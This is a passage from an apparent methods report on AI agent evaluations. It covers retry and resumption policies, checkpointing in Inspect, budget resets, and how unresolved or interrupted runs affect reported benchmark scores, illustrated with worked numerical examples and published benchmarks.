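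A simpler experiment compares whole runs. Iannillo and colleagues ran each task with and without injected faults, keeping the model, scaffold and random seed the same. The larger model failed to complete 20 of 225 runs with faults and seven of 225 without them. An evaluator who blamed the faults for all 20 failures would have overstated their effect, because about seven would have been expected anyway. Across both models, no fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs assigned to the fault condition, in 29 cases because the agent never called a tool.

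Whole-run comparisons are easier to set up because they need no saved state, but they measure how often the agent can solve the task from the beginning, not whether the interrupted run would have succeeded. If the agent had already made a serious mistake when the connection dropped, a new run may succeed even though the old one would have failed.

Replay is expensive because the later part of a run usually costs more than the earlier part. If a complete run costs $2, the conversation grows steadily and there is no caching, the second half costs about $1.50. Eight continuations from the midpoint then cost about $12, six times as much as the original run, and another eight with the fault still present could double that. The harness also has to store the saved states, and it can't restore a live website or other outside service to its earlier state.

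Kapoor and colleagues say they lacked the computing budget to save the state at every point of failure and replay each run with the error corrected. A more practical option is for evaluators to save states at regular intervals and replay a random sample of the runs whose cause of failure is unknown or disputed.

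## Rules for retrying and resuming interrupted runs

Once evaluators know that a fault outside the agent stopped a run, they usually want to repeat or continue it. A bounded resumption policy prevents the agent from getting an unfair second attempt or extra money to spend.

### Four levels of repetition

| Level | What evaluators repeat | What stays as it was | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | One message to the model's provider | The whole run | Long waits |
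| Tool call | One action, such as a file edit or an order | The conversation and files | The action happens twice |
| Run | The attempt, from its first prompt | Nothing | The agent gets a second chance |
| Evaluation | Every run without a valid result | The finished runs | The repeated runs differ from the rest |

Resending a request is usually harmless. Pydantic, which makes software for building agents, distinguishes transport retries from agent retries. In a transport retry, the software resends a failed request, and the failure never appears in the model's input. An agent retry sends the model a new request and requires another reply. This uses tokens and may give the model information about what went wrong, so it should count against the agent's budget.

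When software retries requests at more than one level, the numbers of attempts multiply. According to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, the OpenAI and Anthropic client libraries each retry a failed request twice, and Inspect may add its own retries. If evaluators allow Inspect ten retries, one model call can lead to 11 attempts of three requests each, or 33 requests. By default, Inspect doesn't limit the number of retries. Its waits start at three seconds and double until they reach about 25 minutes before the tenth retry, then stay at 30 minutes. Ten retries involve about 51 minutes of waiting.

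Repeating a tool call is risky because a dropped connection can hide whether the first call worked. If an agent orders a spare part and the confirmation never arrives, a second call may order another one. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a related fault in LangGraph, a software library for building agents. An agent paused for approval before using a tool, and LangGraph ran the tool once after the first approval. When the researchers resumed the run again with a changed decision, LangGraph ran the tool a second time with the old value. Their results were consistent across 240 live runs on two computers, which shows that such faults are reproducible but not how common they are. Evaluators need to check whether an action has already happened before repeating the tool call.

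### The same policy can correct a score or inflate it

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds 30% of the time, gives a wrong answer 50% of the time and returns nothing 20% of the time. If an attempt returns nothing, the evaluators retry it up to twice. They keep all other results.

| Attempt | Runs that reach it | Correct | Wrong | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
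| Second | 20% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Third | 4% | 1.2% | 2% | 0.8% |

The measured success rate is the sum of the "Correct" column, 37.2%. In general, if an attempt succeeds with probability s and is empty with probability e, two retries give

s(1 + e + e²).

If random network faults caused all the empty outputs, the agent's true success rate is 37.5% (30 of every 80 valid attempts), and the retry policy gives an estimate close to that. Without retries, the evaluators would have reported 30%.

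If the agent gave up each time, the empty outputs were valid attempts and the true rate is 30%. The policy still gives 37.2%, which is 7.2 points too high. The outputs look identical in both cases, so evaluators need to check the log for the cause before retrying a run with an empty output.

A policy that repeats every empty output also favours agents that leave answers blank. Another agent might solve the same 30% of tasks but submit a guess whenever it is stuck. The evaluators never repeat its runs, so it scores 30% while the first agent scores 37.2%.

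The causes are often mixed. If the network caused half of the empty outputs and the agent gave up in the other half, the true rate is 30 out of 90, or 33.3%. Repeating every empty run gives 37.2%, repeating none gives 30%, and repeating only the runs that the network stopped gives 33.3%.

Rerunning tasks that the agent answered wrongly would have a much larger effect. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each try solves the task 65.7% of the time if it gets three tries. That score can be useful, but evaluators can't compare it with another agent's score from one try.

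### What a bounded policy has to specify

A policy needs six parts:

- It lists the causes that allow another attempt, and evaluators look for those causes in the log.
- It sets a maximum number of attempts.
- It says how much of the original budget remains after an interruption.
- It treats a submitted answer as final, whether right or wrong.
- It requires a record of every attempt, including those that do not count.
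- It says what happens to a run that is still unresolved at the end.

The maximum number of attempts can be low when interruptions are rare. In the example above, a fourth attempt would add only 0.24 points. If faults stopped half of all attempts, three attempts would leave 12.5% of runs unresolved, and fixing the infrastructure would make more sense than allowing more attempts.

Evaluators also need a rule for choosing among several valid runs, because picking the best one would raise the score. Liu and colleagues chose runs for Accelerate Bench by completion time and status, never by score. Eight of their agents each needed three scored runs on each of 32 tasks, a total of 768. They left 215 other runs unscored because the provider's API was still failing after all permitted retries, and another 13 because a continuation had replaced them. Publishing these counts lets readers see how much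 of the evaluation had to be repeated.

### Budgets that reset

If evaluators give each of three attempts a new $2 budget, the agent can spend $6 in total. If each attempt resumes from the last, the agent keeps its earlier work and can spend all $6 on a single solution. In the earlier example with a growing conversation and no caching, this would raise the number of turns from 41 to 74.

If the evaluators restart every capped run, up to three attempts in total, the agent loses its work but gets a new $2 budget each time. Suppose it solves a task within that budget 40% of the time and otherwise reaches the cap. Restarting then raises its score to 78.4%. In either case, the score no longer measures what the agent can do for $2.

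We think the simplest rule is to count against the cap only the money spent on work that the agent keeps. Suppose the cap is $2 and an outage stops a run after $1.50. If the run resumes from that point, the agent has 50 cents left. If all the work is lost and the run restarts, the agent gets the full $2, because leaving it only 50 cents would penalise it for the outage. Evaluators don't repeat a run that reached its cap, because it has already had its full budget. The total cost of the evaluation should still include the money spent on lost attempts.

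*ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work on AI research problems, applies a similar rule to resumed runs. When an agent continues after a crash, the benchmark adds the estimated cost of the crashed session to the run's spending. Otherwise the cost of the last requests before each crash might not be counted.

In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, a continuation received a fresh eight-hour limit, even if the agent had already worked for several hours. This probably had little effect overall. An earlier set of 842 runs included 91 continuations. Including the runs they continued, these took a median of 2.92 hours in total, and only ten exceeded eight hours.

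The effect may have differed between agents, though. Some agents had only one scored run per task. That run was a continuation on 16 of the 32 tasks for Kimi K3 but on only one for GLM-5.3, so Kimi K3 had far more opportunity to benefit from the fresh time limit.

### Why restarts favour short runs

A restart can change the score even when the budget is fair and the interruption is random. Suppose 100 runs of an agent start at the same time. In half of them the agent finds a good approach and succeeds within an hour, and in the other half it takes a bad approach and fails after eight hours. The true success rate is 50%.

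An outage in the fourth hour stops only the 50 long runs, because the 50 successful ones have already finished. If the evaluators restart the interrupted runs, half of them find the good approach and the score rises to 75%, although the agent has not become any better. If the evaluators resume them instead, they continue on the bad approach and fail, so the score stays at 50%.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) avoids selective restarts by discarding and rerunning a whole block of tasks, including those that had finished. In the example, rerunning the block without an outage would give the correct 50%. The study replaced five blocks or batches. In four of them, the recorded fault had kept tasks from starting or had occurred before an agent's first action in a game. Those tasks could not have been running for long, so restarting them alone would probably have caused little of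 this bias.

Replacing whole blocks also doesn't help when faults affect runs independently. At the 2% hourly risk used earlier, 98% of the one-hour runs and 85% of the eight-hour runs finish without interruption. Restarting each run until it finishes gives a success rate of 53.5%. Repeating the whole block until nothing in it fails gives the same rate on average, because a block with many short runs is more likely to finish without interruption. It also requires more runs, since even a block of ten would finish without interruption only 41% of the time.

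The bias can go the other way if the agent gives up early on some attempts and needs hours of work to succeed on others. Restarting interrupted runs then raises the share of recorded failures, because the short failed runs are more likely to finish before an interruption. Evaluators can check the direction of the bias by comparing how long successful and failed runs of the same task take.

Choosing runs by completion time can have a similar effect. If evaluators start several replacement runs together and count only the first to finish, they favor short runs. They can avoid this by numbering the replacements before starting them and counting the valid run with the lowest number.

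### What a resumed run needs

Resuming an interrupted run avoids much of this bias only if the agent continues from where it stopped. This requires the saved conversation, files, running programs and remaining budget, as does replaying a run for diagnosis.

Restoring the conversation can be difficult because agent programs store it differently. *ResearchGym* rebuilds the list of messages for one scaffold and adds a prompt to continue. Anthropic's resume function did not work reliably during the study, so the researchers gave Claude agents a shortened record of the previous session. OpenAI's Codex could start a new conversation after a failed turn. When this happened, the researchers' software stopped Codex and reopened the original conversation.

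These methods can lead to different results. An agent that receives a shortened record may forget a failed experiment and repeat it, while one with its full conversation would not. If one provider's runs are interrupted more often, this difference could affect the comparison between models.

May and colleagues show that restoring an interrupted agent's data may not be enough. In a further experiment with their resetting Python environment, they passed the agent's variables to the next turn whenever the tool-call limit cut off its code. This eliminated errors about missing variables but closed only 17% of the quality gap (uncertainty range 1% to 36%), and the agents restarted their work as often as before.

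The interrupted code did not continue from where it had stopped, and the agent had no information about which item came next. Its prompt also still included the statement that the environment would erase the variables. The result comes from small models trained for this setting, and a stronger agent might recover better, but it suggests that a resumed agent needs accurate information about what survived. A neutral message can give that information without suggesting a new approach to the task.

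### Retries and checkpoints in Inspect

Inspect's `eval-retry` command, described in UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, reads the log of an interrupted evaluation, keeps the completed runs and repeats those that failed or were cancelled. It writes a new log and leaves the old one in place. Evaluators can change some settings when they retry, for example by allowing fewer simultaneous connections if they suspect a rate limit.

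The command does not retry wrong answers or runs that reached a declared limit, which suits a bounded retry policy. But it also skips any run whose scaffold turned a network error into an empty answer. Evaluators can reissue the command after each failure, so their policy has to set the maximum number of retries.

A separate option, `retry_on_error`, repeats a failed run during the original evaluation. Evaluators choose the number of retries, and Inspect records the earlier errors in the `error_retries` field. UK AISI warns that retrying can change the results if a bug in the agent causes the errors. Tasks that trigger the bug get more attempts and so a better chance of success. UK AISI advises evaluators to check whether retried runs have significantly different results from the others. This comparison works best between runs of the same task, because long, difficult tasks may have both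 more interruptions and lower scores.

A retry starts from the beginning if the run has no checkpoint, which is a saved copy of its state. Inspect creates checkpoints only if evaluators turn the feature on and the scaffold supports it. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), version 0.3.287, released on 31 October 2026, made retries after an error continue from the latest checkpoint. The same retry setting can therefore restart a run or resume it, so readers need to know the Inspect version and whether checkpoints were on.

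UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* sets out what a resumed run gets back:

| Restored | Not restored |
|---|---|
| The conversation, if the scaffold saves it | A tool call that was still running |
| Files in the home folder or other chosen folders | Files elsewhere and in `.cache` folders |
| Tokens, cost, turns and time used by the whole run | Usage under limits on only part of the run |
| Inspect's own record of the run | Running programs, open connections and changes to outside services |

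By default, Inspect saves a checkpoint every 500,000 tokens, once the current turn has finished. In the earlier Sonnet example, with 20,500 tokens per turn, that is about every 25 turns, so a crash could destroy up to 25 turns of work. When the run resumes, Inspect resets the recorded usage to its level at the checkpoint, which leaves the agent enough of its allowance to redo the lost turns. It also does not count the time between the checkpoint and the resumption against the agent's limits.

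Checkpoints from older versions of Inspect are less safe because they resume with usage at zero. An agent that had spent $1.90 of a $2 budget would get another $2 while keeping its work. In current versions, the spending recorded in the checkpoint counts towards the limit. Since version 0.3.277, Inspect also blocks model calls once a run has reached its token or cost limit.

An agent's actions can make its run impossible to resume. Inspect does not restore certain special files, including programs that run with their owner's permissions. An agent might create such a program during a hacking task, and if the run later crashed, it could not be resumed. If evaluators restart these runs from the beginning, agents that create such programs get new attempts more often than agents that don't.

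Checkpointing can also fail without stopping the evaluation. METR uses Inspect in its evaluation system, Hawk, and recommends testing checkpoints on a short run before relying on them for a multi-day run. A useful test is to stop the short run deliberately and check that it resumes with its files and recorded spending intact.

Some runs hang again each time an operator kills and retries the evaluation. Inspect's `--incomplete-action error` setting lets evaluators record such runs as final errors. A second setting, `--incomplete-max`, prevents this from happening automatically to too many runs. With a maximum of 10%, for instance, an outage that interrupted most of the evaluation would not turn all those runs into final errors.

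Finally, evaluators need to keep the logs from failed attempts. The `eval-set` command, which runs a group of evaluations and retries unfinished ones, normally deletes these logs after the retries. UK AISI's *inspect eval-set* lists a `--no-retry-cleanup` option that keeps them. Without it, a reader may be unable to check how many attempts a successful run took.

### Four published policies

Published benchmarks follow very different rules. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on questions about the files on a simulated personal computer. The agent in *VideoGen-Agent* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses search, simulation and video tools to make short videos. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents benefit from what they saved in earlier sessions. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) studies how agents respond when tools fail.

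| Study | What the researchers repeat | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Empty answers, malformed outputs, tool failures and hard timeouts | Wrong answers count as failures |
| Li and colleagues | Failed operations and failed runs, with at most three tries of each | They flag the run as unresolved |
| Xue and colleagues | Failed model calls, under each agent's own rules | A crashed or timed-out session scores zero |
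| Gupta | Runs that had not started before a pause | Interrupted runs keep an unknown outcome |

Yang and colleagues give each rerun the same budget and do not rerun wrong answers, but their triggers for a rerun are too broad. An empty answer may mean that the agent gave up, a malformed output is usually the agent's mistake, and a timeout may mean that the agent was too slow for the stated limit. In the example, this policy turned 30% into 37.2%. Its effect would be largest for agents that often run out of time or return nothing. Repeating only the runs that an external fault stopped would remove most of the problem.

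The retry policy in *VideoGen-Agent* sets a clear maximum and includes a rule for unresolved runs, though no run remained unresolved. Li and colleagues separately retry failures of the model that judges the videos, so a scoring error does not give the agent another attempt. But they also repeat runs in which the agent used up its permitted interactions, and those runs are budget-limited.

The agent scored 75.6 on a test of 600 prompts, 19.1 points more than the 56.5 scored by the video generator it was built on. If 5% of runs used up their interactions and would have scored zero without a repeat, repeating them would have added about 3.8 points. Such runs would have to be about 25% of the total to explain the whole gain. The policy may therefore have raised the score, but it probably does not account for most of the improvement.

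Xue and colleagues avoid second chances by giving a zero to every session that crashes or reaches its time limit, so any outage long enough to stop a session counts against the agent. Some agents also recover from short faults better than others. One agent program, nanobot, retries a failed model call after waits of 1, 2 and 4 seconds, while another, Agent-Zero, retries up to twice, waiting 1.5 seconds each time. If a fault lasts five seconds, nanobot's last retry comes after seven seconds and succeeds, but Agent-Zero has already stopped retrying.

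This matters less for the benchmark's main result, which compares the same agent with and without access to its saved information, because both conditions use the same retry rules. A crash can still affect them differently if it happens while the agent is supposed to be learning. The agent may then have nothing useful to retrieve, which lowers its score only in the condition where it can use saved information, so the measured benefit of saving would be too small.

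Gupta takes the strictest approach to repeating runs. In one experiment, the third stage had 864 planned runs and paused after 420, five of which had ended in infrastructure failures. Gupta resumed with only the 444 runs that had not started and left the outcomes of the five failed runs as unknown. In a separate experiment, two repeated runs succeeded, but Gupta kept the original outcomes as unknown.

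This rules out selective second attempts, which is especially useful here because many of the tool failures are deliberate, and a loose retry rule could erase the behaviour the benchmark is meant to measure. The policy works because few runs were lost (five of the first 420). It would be much less useful where interruptions are as common as they were for Buchanan and colleagues.

A pause can also separate runs made under different conditions. Gupta checked for this by removing pairs with one run before the pause and one after. In the 82 complete pairs left, the agent succeeded 54 times with the recovery policy under test and 48 times with the safety policy used for comparison. Gupta calls this weak evidence because the pause did not divide the tasks at random. Alternating between the conditions would reduce the problem in advance.

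### A sample policy

An evaluator could adopt the following rules before starting:

1. After a rate limit, overload or dropped connection, resend the request up to ten times and wait as long as the provider asks.
2. If the run still stops because of a fault outside the agent and the stated conditions, resume it from the last checkpoint with its conversation, files, time and spending restored.
3. If no checkpoint works, restart the run with its original budget.
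4. Allow three attempts in total, counting the first attempt and every resumption or restart.
5. Do not repeat a run that submitted an answer, gave up, damaged its own sandbox or reached a declared limit. If the cause is unknown, label the run and do not repeat it.
6. Log every attempt and score the first valid one.
7. After the third attempt, mark the run as unresolved and apply the scoring rule chosen in advance.

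In the 30/50/20 example, these rules give 37.2% if the network caused the empty outputs and the log shows it. If the agent gave up, they give the correct 30%.

A maximum of three attempts may be too low for very long tasks. With a 2% risk of interruption per hour, about 24% of 48-hour runs would remain unresolved after three attempts that each started from the beginning. If each attempt instead resumed the previous one with little lost work, about 7% would remain unresolved. Evaluators could reduce that share further by allowing more resumptions while keeping the limit on restarts, since a resumed agent keeps its earlier mistakes and spending.

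## How unresolved runs enter the score and the report

Once the permitted retries are used up, evaluators can count the unresolved runs as failures, exclude them, or report the lowest and highest scores the agent could have received if those runs had been resolved. The choice can change which of two agents appears better.

### Three scores from the same runs

Two agents each attempt the same 200 tasks, with one run per task. Agent A solves 90, fails 80 and has 30 unresolved runs. Agent B solves 98 and fails 102.

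| Treatment of unresolved runs | Agent A | Agent B | Assumption about A's 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 90/200 = 45% | 49% | None would have passed |
| Exclude them | 90/170 = 52.9% | 49% | They would have passed as often as the other 170 |
| Report a range | 45–60% | 49% | None |

Agent B leads by 4 points if the evaluators count unresolved runs as failures, and Agent A leads by almost 4 if they exclude them. The range includes 49%, so it doesn't establish which agent ranks higher.

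If a share r of the unresolved runs would have passed, Agent A's full score is

(90 + 30r) / 200.

Excluding the runs has the same effect as setting r to 52.9%, which assumes that about 16 of the 30 would have passed. The two agents tie if eight would have passed. A reader who knows all three counts can therefore ask whether more than eight would have passed, which is easier to judge than whether 45% or 52.9% is the right score.

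Exclusion is unbiased only if the lost runs are no harder or easier than the rest. That is often doubtful, because long tasks give a connection more time to fail. Suppose half of the 200 tasks are short and half are long:

| Tasks | Solved | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate without unresolved runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 short | 70 | 28 | 2 | 71.4% |
| 100 long | 20 | 52 | 28 | 27.8% |

Most of the lost runs were on long tasks, which Agent A seldom solves. Weighting short and long tasks equally again lowers its score from 52.9% to 49.6% and removes almost all of its lead over Agent B. This correction still assumes that the lost runs in each group would have succeeded as often as the completed ones.

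Agent B's results on the 30 affected tasks also help in comparing the two agents. If B solved only six of them, it solved 92 of the other 170 (54.1%) and beats A on the tasks both completed. If B solved 21, it solved 77 of the other 170 (45.3%) and A is ahead. Comparing the agents on the same 170 tasks removes the difference in difficulty, but the result applies only to those tasks.

The range of possible scores is as wide as the share of planned runs without a score. In the additional experiments of *From Evidence to Action*, that share was about half a percent, so how those runs were counted hardly affected the result. If an evaluation lost 27% of its runs, as Buchanan and colleagues did before their analysis of how runs end, the range would be 27 points wide. An agent that solved 60% of the remaining runs could have a score across all planned runs anywhere from 43.8% to 70.8%.

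Some benchmarks have a policy of counting unresolved runs as failures, which gives the lowest possible score. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biological data, does this with crashed and missing runs and calls it conservative. That is accurate when the score is used to claim that an agent can do the work. If a developer claims that a model cannot do something dangerous, the conservative figure is the highest possible score, which counts those runs as successes.

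### Missing runs in published results

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that professional developers checked. Epoch attributes the gap to infrastructure problems.

The 23 missing problems are 4.6% of the benchmark. A hypothetical model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70.0%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%. If OpenAI left out the same problems for both models, comparing them is fair. Comparing either model with one that attempted all 500 is riskier, since problems that are hard to set up may also be hard to solve.

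In their study of desktop agents, Kumar and colleagues report that the main agent solved 290 of 361 tasks, and they describe two faulty runs. In one, a provider's content filter stopped the run because the task's screen showed a plaintext password and text about a jail-escape test. The harness resent the identical request and then stopped retrying. In the other, a programming error crashed the benchmark's scorer.

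The researchers counted both runs as failures, which they said made their results conservative by one to two tasks. The published score is 80.3%. Excluding both runs would raise it to 80.8%, and counting both as successes would raise it to 80.9%. Because the researchers disclosed the two runs, readers can see that the choice changes the score by at most 0.6 points.

Evaluators can treat the filter and the crash differently. A customer of that provider would encounter the same filter, so a company choosing an agent may want to count the filtered run as a failure. The scorer's crash provides no information about the agent, whatever the evaluation is for.

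Unresolved runs had a larger effect in Accelerate Bench, where safety classifiers stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs. Liu and colleagues gave those runs zero, which left Opus at 59.4%, against 67.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. With full marks on all three, Opus would have scored 68.8%, so its possible scores range from below Sonnet's to above it.

However, full marks would require a program that takes no time to run. When Liu and colleagues replaced Opus's stopped runs with Sonnet's results on the same three tasks, Opus's score rose to 65.2%. That increase implies that Sonnet had saved about 62% of the running time on those tasks, on average. Opus would have needed to save about 85% to draw level.

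From the same figures, Sonnet's score on the other 29 tasks works out at about 68.0%, while Opus's was 65.6%. The stopped runs therefore account for more than 5 points of the eight-point gap. The remaining 2.4 points are about as much as the score of one of the benchmark's other agents ordinarily varies between repeated runs.

Evaluators disagree on how to handle unresolved runs. Liu and colleagues report that Vals AI, a company that tests models, let an older Claude model take over when Claude Opus 5 refused a task. Vals AI published two Terminal-Bench scores, one that included the older model's results and one that counted those tasks as failures. The company Artificial Analysis counts a completed task the same way whichever model completes it. Its score therefore measures a service that combines both models, which may be what a customer buys, rather than the newer model alone.

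### What Inspect leaves out of the average

In UK AISI's Inspect software, evaluators set the tolerance for errors with `fail_on_error`. It can be true or false, a share of runs such as 0.1, or a number of runs such as 5. If all 30 of Agent A's unresolved runs raised errors, the settings would have these effects:

| Setting | What happens |
|---|---|
| True (the default) | The evaluation stops at the first error |
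| 0.1 | The evaluation fails, because 30 errors are more than 10% of 200 runs |
| 0.2 | The evaluation finishes and reports 52.9% |
| False | The evaluation finishes and reports 52.9%, and would do so with any number of errors |

Inspect calculates the average from the 170 scored runs, so a tolerant setting excludes unresolved runs even if nobody chose to exclude them. Even a threshold of 0.1 allows a 10-point range in the score.

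Evaluators can reverse this with the `score_on_error` setting, which makes Inspect score whatever the agent had produced before the error. If none of that unfinished work passed, Agent A would score 45%. UK AISI notes that the errors still count towards the threshold, so evaluators can score every run and still mark the evaluation as failed if too many runs had errors.

The counts that Inspect publishes can omit a run whose scoring fails with an error. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four runs. One answer is correct, and one is wrong. In the third run, scoring fails with an error. In the fourth, the grading model returns a verdict that the software cannot read. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, with two scored runs and one unscored run. The third run appears in neither count, so a reader who checks only the unscored count will miss it.

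A missing run can also go unnoticed when each task has several runs. Inspect normally averages the runs of a task first. If one run is correct and another is unscored, the task gets full marks and Inspect counts it as scored. This may be a reasonable estimate for the task, but the missing run then appears only in the records of individual runs, not in the summary.

In Inspect, a content filter's effect on the average also depends on the `fail_on_refusal` setting. By default, Inspect does not treat a model refusal as an error and scores what the agent produced, usually as a failure. With the setting on, Inspect treats the refusal as an error and excludes the run from the average. Two evaluators with identical logs could therefore publish different scores for a model that often refuses.

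Scorers can attach a reason to each score, and some reasons identify the part that failed. "Grader_failed" means that the grading model failed, while "no_response" means that the tested model returned nothing. These reasons help only if the scorer receives accurate information. If a scaffold turns a rate-limit error into an empty answer, the scorer may record "no_response", which attributes the failure to the model even though the provider rejected the request.

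### Missing runs and ordinary variation

An agent's score also varies when nothing interrupts its runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models with two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks.

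The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Devstral-2, for example, averaged 63.8% with one scaffold, but its scores ranged from 60.6% to 66.6%. They varied this much even at a temperature of zero, which in theory removes chance. Small differences in how the provider's hardware and software process each request can still change a word, and one changed word early in a run can lead to a different solution.

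The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two equally good agents scored once each would differ by more than about 4.2 points one time in 20. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a published improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

Agents A and B attempted only 200 tasks, and scores vary more on a smaller benchmark. At that size, the same agents' standard deviation would be about 2.4 points, and the gap would have to exceed about 6.6 points to be equally convincing. Even if the evaluators recovered all 30 missing runs, a single run per task could not show whether a 4-point difference was real.

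More runs reduce this random error, because lucky and unlucky results increasingly cancel out. With ten runs per task, a standard deviation of 1.5 points falls to about 0.5. Interruptions counted as failures do not cancel out, because they never raise a score.

The table shows an agent with a true success rate of 60% that loses 5% of its runs to outages. The evaluators count the lost runs as failures, which lowers the agent's score by 3 points if those runs would have passed as often as the others. With a single run per task, the standard deviation is 1.8 points, the highest in the study.

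| Runs per task | Average score | Where 95% of scores fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 53.5–60.5% |
| 4 | 57% | 55.2–58.8% |
| 10 | 57% | 55.9–58.1% |

A score of 60% is still possible with one run per task. Running each task ten times narrows the margin of error around the wrong number, which makes the estimate look more trustworthy.

Statistical tests can't distinguish a difference in ability from one caused by a provider's outages. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many runs a comparison needs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about nine runs per task for each agent give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. They would be just as likely to detect a 2-point difference caused by one provider's outages.

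Extra runs help when evaluators use them to make up for lost ones. If a task has nine valid runs and one lost run, the average of the nine is usually a good estimate for that task. Evaluators need to assume only that the lost run was like the other runs of the same task, not like runs of every other task. Even this weaker assumption fails if long runs are more likely to be lost and less likely to succeed.

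Random variation moved single scores by up to 6.0 points in the study, and Anthropic's resource settings moved a Terminal-Bench score by about the same amount. Agent A's missing runs leave a 15-point range of possible scores, so fixing the interruptions matters more for Agent A than repeating the completed runs.

### A report for Agent A

Readers need enough detail to recalculate the score with unresolved runs treated differently. The table below gives invented but consistent details for Agent A. The evaluators allowed three attempts per run, as in the sample policy.

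| Item | Agent A |
|---|---|
| Limits | $2 and 100 steps per run. Cost uses billed prices, including cache discounts. One step is one model reply. The agent did not know its limits |
| Cap-hit rate | Cost limit: 24 runs (12%), of which two passed. Step limit: six runs (3%), none passed |
| Interrupted attempts by cause | Provider outage 63, spent quota 27, sandbox crash 12, dropped connection 6; total 108 |
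| Retries and restarts | 1,140 requests sent again, 52 resumptions, 26 restarts |
| Unresolved runs | 30 (15%): 21 from provider outages and nine from the spent quota |
| Denominator | 200 planned runs, 170 scored; coverage 85% |
| Total cost | $228, including $41 for failed attempts |
| Score, unresolved runs as failures | 45.0% |
| Score, unresolved runs excluded | 52.9% |
| Score range | 45.0–60.0% |

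Readers can check the entries against one another. The 200 first attempts, 52 resumptions and 26 restarts make 278 attempts. Subtracting the 108 interrupted attempts leaves 170, the number of scored runs. If a published table doesn't add up, some runs are probably missing from the report.

Runs that reached a limit stay in the denominator because the agent ran under the stated conditions. The score range accounts only for the 30 unresolved runs, and a separate bound for capped runs shows how much a larger budget could add to the score.

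The cost per solved task should also include failed attempts. Agent A's evaluation cost $2.53 per solved task, or $2.08 without the $41. Tasks that the agent fails can also be expensive. In the desktop study by Kumar and colleagues, a solved task cost 8.5 cents on average and a failed one 31.2 cents. Failures made up a fifth of the tasks but almost half of the spending, so the average cost of a solved task understates what a customer would pay for each solution.

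Published reports already contain parts of such a table. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) lists reruns, unmeasured runs and excluded runs separately for each agent tested. Each agent made 882 runs. Readers can use the separate counts to check whether one agent received more reruns than another, which they couldn't do with a single total for the whole study.

The final coverage figure doesn't show how much repair an evaluation needed. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) reports coverage, which it calls "availability", and separately counts the records that failed a check before the researchers resolved the problem. Of 186 records, 90 (almost half) had failed a check of the grading.

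Evaluators also need to choose the main score before they see the results. Otherwise Agent A's developer could publish 52.9% while Agent B's developer insists on 45%, and both could defend their choice. *ETA* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out physical tasks, requires researchers to fix the exclusion rules and the main denominator in advance. If the main denominator includes every run, the score that excludes faulty runs is only supplementary.

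In paired tests, where an agent attempts the same task with and without some change, *ETA* discards both runs if a fault may have affected either one. This keeps the comparison balanced, although difficult tasks may still lose more pairs.

When an agent damages its environment too badly for the scorer to work, *InfraBench* labels the run "uncovered" and gives it zero in the main score. The label lets readers distinguish the run from an ordinary wrong answer.

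For most capability benchmarks, counting unresolved runs as failures gives a sensible main score if the range appears next to it. This score uses every planned run, and evaluators can't raise it by reclassifying failures as outages. But when the range is wide enough to change the ranking, the evaluators have not established a ranking and should not publish one.

### Outages that users also face

One objection is that users suffer outages too. If Agent A's provider is often unavailable, the agent's customers will lose work, and a benchmark that doesn't count those failures makes the product look better than it is.

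The objection is partly right, because a customer who plans to use the same provider cares whether the work gets done, whatever the reason for a failure. But the 45% score is a poor estimate of that customer's experience. Nine of the 30 unresolved runs failed because the evaluators had used up their own quota. Without those nine, the score is 90 out of 191, or 47.1%. A customer may also be able to wait an hour and try again, or buy the same model from another provider.

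A separate reliability figure gives the customer better information. Of Agent A's 200 runs, 156 finished on the first attempt without an interruption, or 78%. After the permitted retries, 170 had a valid result, or 85%. The share of runs with a valid result and the success rate among those runs multiply to give the combined score:

85% × 52.9% = 45%.

With both figures, a customer can replace the evaluators' completion rate with that of their own provider. If the provider completes 99% of runs, the estimated score rises to 52.4%, provided the lost runs were typical. With only the combined score of 45%, the customer could not tell a capable agent on an unreliable service from a weaker agent on a reliable one, and the two need different remedies.

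An agent's reliability after an interruption is also a separate measurement from the reliability of the service. The fault-robustness ratio described earlier measures how well an agent copes when a tool fails during a task, but it can't measure how often the provider fails, because the researchers cause the faults themselves.

To measure the service, evaluators need to state the provider, the account's usage tier, the dates and the number of parallel runs. They also need to spread the runs over time, because 200 runs from one afternoon are much weaker evidence about a provider than 200 runs from across a month.
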